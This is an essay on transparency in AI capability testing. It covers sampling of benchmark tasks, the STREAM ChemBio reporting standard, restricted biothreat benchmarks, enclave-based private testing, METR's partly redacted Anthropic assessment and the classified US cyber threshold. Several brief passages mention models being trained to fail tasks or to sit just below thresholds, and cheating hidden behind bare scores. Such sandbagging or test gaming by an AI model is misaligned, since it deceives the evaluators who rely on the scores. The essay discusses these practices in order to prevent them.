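A tester can publish a small random sample of tasks, with transcripts of the model's attempts, and share the rest privately with governments, auditors and other developers. Readers of the sample can see how hard the tasks are and whether the model failed for a trivial reason, such as a broken tool.

Even a small sample can reveal widespread faults. OpenAI's investigation of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A random sample of 20 tasks would have included at least one flawed task about 97% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognise the flaw. If only 1% of tasks were faulty, a sample of that size would probably miss them all.

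The sample must be random, because a developer that picks its own examples can leave out the embarrassing ones. To prevent suspicion, the developer could first publish a hash of the full task list and then use a public lottery draw to choose the sample. An auditor with the full list could confirm that the developer had not changed it. In biology, someone would still have to remove hazardous details from the chosen tasks, and the tester would have to replace the published tasks in future tests.

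Where even a sample is too risky, readers depend on the developer's description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what that description should contain for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its designers consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

- Relevance: the threat and capability being tested, which scores would count as evidence for or against that capability, and an example question with an answer.
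- Construction and scoring: the number and type of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how reliable the marking is.
- Elicitation: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to draw out its best performance.
- Performance: average or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how people performed on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible.
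- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, so a typical evaluation has to meet 22 or 23. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets fully and half a point for each it meets partly. The information must be in the model report itself. A developer can't rely on a human score published in the benchmark's original paper, for example, because readers may miss it or the developer may have changed the test. OpenAI changed LAB-Bench's protocol questions from multiple choice to open-ended when it tested its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but earlier scores were no longer directly comparable.

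A sample answer in the standard shows how a developer can commit in advance to an interpretation of test scores. The developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence of that ability and would require more testing. The developer then cannot change the threshold after seeing that its model scored, say, 62%.

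STREAM allows developers to omit sensitive details without losing points if they give those details to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute. The report then includes the third party's statement. Developers can also black out much of an example question. The standard's example removes the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty relative to the rest of the test.

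The value of this arrangement depends on what the third party did. A statement that an institute received the marking scheme is much weaker evidence than a statement that it re-marked a sample of answers and got similar scores. STREAM also grades only the quality of reporting, so a clear account of a bad test can earn full marks. If a reader adds up the points, a report that omits its elicitation methods loses only one out of about 23, even though the omission may make a low score on the test itself meaningless.

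STREAM's designers expect to revise it. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applied it to three reports that developers published before the standard existed, partly to learn which recommendations were difficult to follow. Those on elicitation are likely to be among them, since few of the documents in Angulo and colleagues' review described it fully.

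### Tests shared only with trusted users

SecureBio published its method and results for the Virology Capabilities Test, but it gives the questions only to developers and researchers it has approved. This limits both misuse and contamination. It also lets SecureBio decide who can look for mistakes in the questions, and each new user adds to the risk of a leak.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts in three versions. One version names specific bacteria and places, another replaces the bacteria with a blank, and the third also removes the places. An approved tester can fill in the blanks, so the test can use real biological weapons agents without naming them in every copy.

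Many tests substitute a harmless organism for a dangerous one. A model's score may be higher or lower than it would be on the dangerous organism, because different information is available about each. For example, laboratory instructions for plague bacteria are scarcer than those for common gut bacteria, but the history of plague as a weapon is well documented.

The benchmark has no answer key, which makes it less useful to an attacker but expensive to score. In the pilot, 15 experts rated 942 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Each expert rated roughly 200 to 400 responses, which works out to about three to six ratings per response. Another panel might rate the same responses differently, so an outsider would need both the responses and the ratings to check the result.

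Ackerman and colleagues also withheld the name of the model, because it rarely refused dangerous requests. The model was openly available, so withholding its name prevented independent researchers from warning its users. The Frontier Model Forum recommends naming models that are already public so that security experts can respond, but it also advises against drawing attention to especially vulnerable ones. Telling the developer privately is a reasonable first step, although a developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

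### Running a private test on a private model

Sometimes neither side wants to hand over its material. A developer may refuse to give its model's weights to a tester, while the tester may fear that the developer will train on the questions. Secure hardware offers a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's secrets. Some processors can create an isolated area, often called a secure enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would work as follows:

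1. The developer and the tester inspect a program that will run the test and agree on what it may release, such as a single score.
2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and produces a signed statement containing the program's hash.
3. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they approved and that the signature came from genuine hardware.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the tester sends the encrypted questions. Only the program in the enclave can decrypt them.
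5. The program runs the model, marks the answers, releases the agreed result and deletes the rest.

Both sides must trust the chip's manufacturer, and attackers have sometimes found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. The signed statement proves which program ran, but not that the developer supplied the model it sells. To show that, the developer would have to publish a hash of the model's weights, and an auditor would have to compare it with the model in use.

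A bare score may also hide cheating. Nobody can check how the model succeeded if the enclave deletes the transcripts, but releasing them would reveal some of the questions. One compromise is to let an approved auditor read selected transcripts inside the enclave. An enclave is easier to use for a fixed set of questions than for a cyber range, where the model needs a simulated network and testers often have to fix problems during the test.

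### What METR could publish about Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw far more than the public did. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time researchers studied the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

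METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

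Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it described the missing evidence in a table. The published and withheld parts compare as follows:

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The index results, their uncertainty and METR's estimate of about 2 times | Key intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
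| How much is due to AI? | A guess of about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's reasons for attributing it to AI |
| Could something slow it down? | The conclusion that no clear bottleneck stood in the way | The details of possible bottlenecks |
| What happens next? | Researchers' reports of "signs of life" for more autonomous AI research | Details of the company's forecasts |

Readers can check the speed better than the cause. They can repeat the calculation using the scores and release dates of public models, but they can't test the unreleased models in METR's analysis, which affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Kinniment and colleagues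 later published evidence on the same subject from public models, so other testers can try to reproduce it.

When METR included models from all developers in the index, its estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The published evidence therefore makes some acceleration likely but leaves considerable doubt about whether the rate has doubled.

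That doubt matters because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly caused the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Readers must therefore take this second condition largely on trust.

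Anthropic's reason for the redactions, to avoid speeding up other developers, is plausible. Estimates of how quickly its algorithms were improving, or of what was slowing that improvement, could show a rival where to invest. But this does not explain why only one outside organisation should judge the evidence. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same access, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report. A second opinion would be useful because METR's own team had some disagreements, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

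METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, and METR reached no conclusion on that question.

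The assessment also exposed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR could point this out because it had read both versions and was free to publish its conclusion.

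## The United States' classified capability threshold

The US government keeps secret both its test for cyber capability and the result that would cross its threshold, so outsiders have much less to argue about than they did with Anthropic's threshold. Readers of METR's assessment could not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they knew that the company's threshold was a doubling of progress, so they could argue about whether Anthropic had reached it.

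### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to build "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it next.

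The NSA's director decides where the threshold lies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Federal Register text is slightly ambiguous about whether the director also decides which models have crossed it, but commentators generally read it that way. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

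Early access lasts up to 30 days. The order counts these days back from a model's planned release to the other trusted partners, which can come earlier than the public release that news reports often count from. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump rejected it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), his AI adviser, David Sacks, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying releases.

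The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says the purpose is to give the government an "early look" at powerful models so that it is more aware of security risks. The order also tells agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models for defence, so a covered model may be useful as well as dangerous.

Crossing the threshold triggers no duty, and a developer can decline to take part even after the NSA labels its model. State laws and the EU's AI Act, by contrast, at least hold a developer to its own framework. The order disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute.

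Developers cannot decline the label itself, however. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge its label.

### What is on the record

The government began restricting models before its threshold was due. On 12 June, seven weeks before the deadline, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested the limit.

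The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. The administration later lifted the controls, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 public in July. The two cases are good evidence that developers risk a great deal by refusing a request, but weak evidence about the classified threshold, because the agencies still had weeks left to build it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals of that period "opaque, almost vibes-based".

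On 3 August, a White House official announced that the agencies had completed the framework by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and that both the threshold and the benchmark are classified. The order does not classify the framework, but the official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

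White House staff privately briefed companies on the framework the next day. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those with access to the details. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

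The White House also told major developers that the testing programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director was promoting American open-source AI to the world on the same day. The exclusion is awkward because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once it is released, so only a test before release could keep it out of attackers' hands.

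The NSA has said it wants more than the order offers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on 27 August, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy of a model on government computers, or using a model to test classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased model.

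### What unnamed sources have reported

In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), a reprint of the report, includes a White House official's reply that the government does not approve releases.

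*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December, went further, reporting that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. It compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The article names no source or model, gives no date or number, and does not connect any rejection to the classified benchmark. The models could include Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public.

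The same article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether they all did.

Two days later, the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But the agency would not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial and the report are compatible, since a pause in one line of research need not slow the whole field.

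The pressure on developers in June 2026 is therefore well documented, but only one article so far reports a standing system in which officials reject models before release. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton in October to lead a new AI task force. Clayton's office oversees the NSA, and his appointment is at least consistent with closer involvement by the intelligence agencies.

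### The case for secrecy

The order doesn't explain why the benchmark is classified, but there are good reasons for it. The test tasks would reveal which attacks worry the government. If many of them involved one type of power-station controller, a foreign intelligence service would learn where American officials thought the grid was weak. Even a task without technical detail can be an attention hazard. If a public benchmark had included a section on breaking encryption, every rival would have known last summer that the NSA considered this within reach of AI. Instead, the companies and the government kept the matter private for months, until the NSA issued a public warning in early December. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' work.

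Secrecy also makes the test harder to game. Developers can't train a model to fail tasks they have never seen, or keep its score just below a threshold they don't know. The test tasks are also less likely to end up in the model's training data.

The NSA can also use material that no public test could include, such as software flaws it has found but not disclosed, or attack tools captured from foreign hackers. Tasks built from this material are unlikely to be in any model's training data and may resemble real attacks more closely than a simulated office network does. A classified test could therefore be more valid than a public one. Even Senator Ted Budd, a Republican who has criticised part of the policy, called the NSA's expertise and resources critical in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) and warned that adversaries might steal the technology.

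These reasons for secrecy are stronger for the tasks than for the threshold. An attacker would learn nothing from a score of "60%" on an unseen test, and a developer would learn almost nothing. To make a published threshold useful, the government would have to describe it in words, such as the ability to break into a hardened company network without help. OpenAI already publishes thresholds of this kind, so a similar description from the NSA would reveal little new information.

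Withholding the whole framework is even harder to justify on security grounds, since it covers matters such as confidentiality, intellectual property and the choice of trusted partners. If a few passages are sensitive, the government could remove them and publish the rest.

Secrecy also brings a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

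### What secrecy costs

Developers can't predict whether the government will cover their models, because they know neither the test nor the threshold. Suppose they knew that the NSA's threshold was a certain completion rate on the British range The Last Ones, but not what that rate was. If a model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, a developer with no earlier view of its true rate would put the model's chance of being over the threshold at more than 99% for a threshold of 20%, about 73% for 50%, and about 5% for 80%. More attempts would give a better estimate of the model's ability but would not help the developer learn which threshold applies.

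The order partly solves this by letting developers ask about a model they are building. That helps with the next release, but not with deciding how much security to build over the next two years. It also helps only developers who know how the process works. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the private briefings had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers.

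Errors in a classified test are also likely to last longer. Expert reviewers missed many flaws in SWE-bench Verified, and only people with security clearance can look for similar ones in the NSA's test. The government does not publish its labels, so outsiders can't compare them with the results of other tests. If the benchmark missed a dangerous model, the public might not find out until there was an attack.

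Public testing by the government might have provided a partial check. But officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. In his letter, Senator Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. Any pause was short or had exceptions, because CAISI and the British institute published their results on Kimi K3 in July.

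The NSA also judges models against a standard it sets itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The NSA has an interest in the result because it wants to use these models. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency has been testing whether Mythos can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A low threshold would give the NSA early access to more models, whether or not they were dangerous. Nothing suggests that the NSA chose the threshold for this reason, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

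Allies have the same difficulty. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian proposal for an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, argues that states cannot act together on a threshold if they did not help define it and cannot see when a model crosses it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In the United States, cleared members of Congress can receive secret briefings, but they cannot use what they learn to persuade voters or uncleared colleagues that the law should change.

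### Which benefits of a threshold remain

A threshold can be public even when the test for it is secret. For example, a company may describe a dangerous ability in its policy but keep the test questions private. The public knows much less when the threshold is secret too.

| Benefit of a measured threshold | Secret test, public threshold | Secret test, secret threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide what counts as dangerous before they see a result | Yes, and others can hold them to it | Only if someone inside the government prevents later changes |
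| Developers can plan ahead | Roughly | No, though they can ask about a model under development |
| Outsiders can check the decision | Partly, by comparing it with public tests | No |
| Companies face the same standard | Yes, if the tester is fair | Perhaps, but only the government knows |
| Rivals can agree to pause at the same point | Yes, if they trust the tester | Only if the government tells each of them |

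The arrangement in the last column keeps one real benefit for the government, which can use the threshold to decide which models need a closer look and to compare models on the same tasks. This should improve on the decisions of June 2026, which officials made without a finished benchmark. A secret threshold could also restrain officials who want to favour or punish a company, if someone with access to it is willing to object.

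Outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from case-by-case judgement. If the NSA labelled one company's model but not a rival's similar model, the reason could be a difference in ability, a change in the threshold or a political favour. People who disagree about AI cannot base an if-then commitment on evidence that most of them will never see.

### Proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research and development centres assess models and evaluation standards. These independent organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term work for the government. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The government already approves cloud services in a similar way.

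Using these centres would keep nearly all the benefits of secrecy, because they already have secure facilities. They also take no money from AI developers. But they depend on government sponsors, and the proposal presents their existing ties to the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage. A centre could readily report a broken task or a scoring error, but it might be slower to tell a sponsor that the threshold is in the wrong place. A ten-day assessment would also use a third of the 30-day window.

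If the assessors' reports stayed classified, the public would learn only that a check had taken place. An unclassified summary could report the share of tasks with faults and whether the NSA fixed them, without describing any task.

The federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing them would not reveal how the NSA tests a model, since they concern only who may use it. It would also address a concern that Adam Conner raises in the Center for American Progress article. Conner argues that under the present rules, the administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other's.

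In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner proposes that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would be subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

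Disclosure is the easiest of these to combine with a secret test. The government could name the restricted model, the legal authority and the end date without revealing any of the test's tasks. Rivals and attackers would learn from the announcement that the model was powerful, but developers usually advertise that themselves. Judges can examine classified evidence in private, though they often defer to the government on national security, and a lawsuit could easily outlast a 30-day delay. An override by Congress is the hardest to combine with secrecy, because most members would have to vote without seeing the evidence, and a public debate would draw attention to the ability that officials wanted to keep secret.

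These remedies apply once the government restricts a model. They would not help a developer whose model is labeled but not formally restricted, or one that delays a release after a private request. A disclosure law would also have to cover private requests, since OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began with one.

Budd's request suggests an easier step, running public tests alongside the secret one. CAISI could publish scores on a range such as The Last Ones, and the NSA could announce that any model that completes the range should expect a review. This would give developers a rough warning while keeping the classified tasks secret. CAISI would have to replace the range once models could reliably complete it.

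The NSA could also use hashing to commit to a threshold without revealing it. It would write down the threshold, add a long random string so that nobody could guess the text, and publish a hash of both before testing began. An inspector with clearance could later confirm that the NSA had applied the same threshold to every company. The hash would not show whether the threshold was sensible, so the NSA would still need assessors who could examine the test itself.
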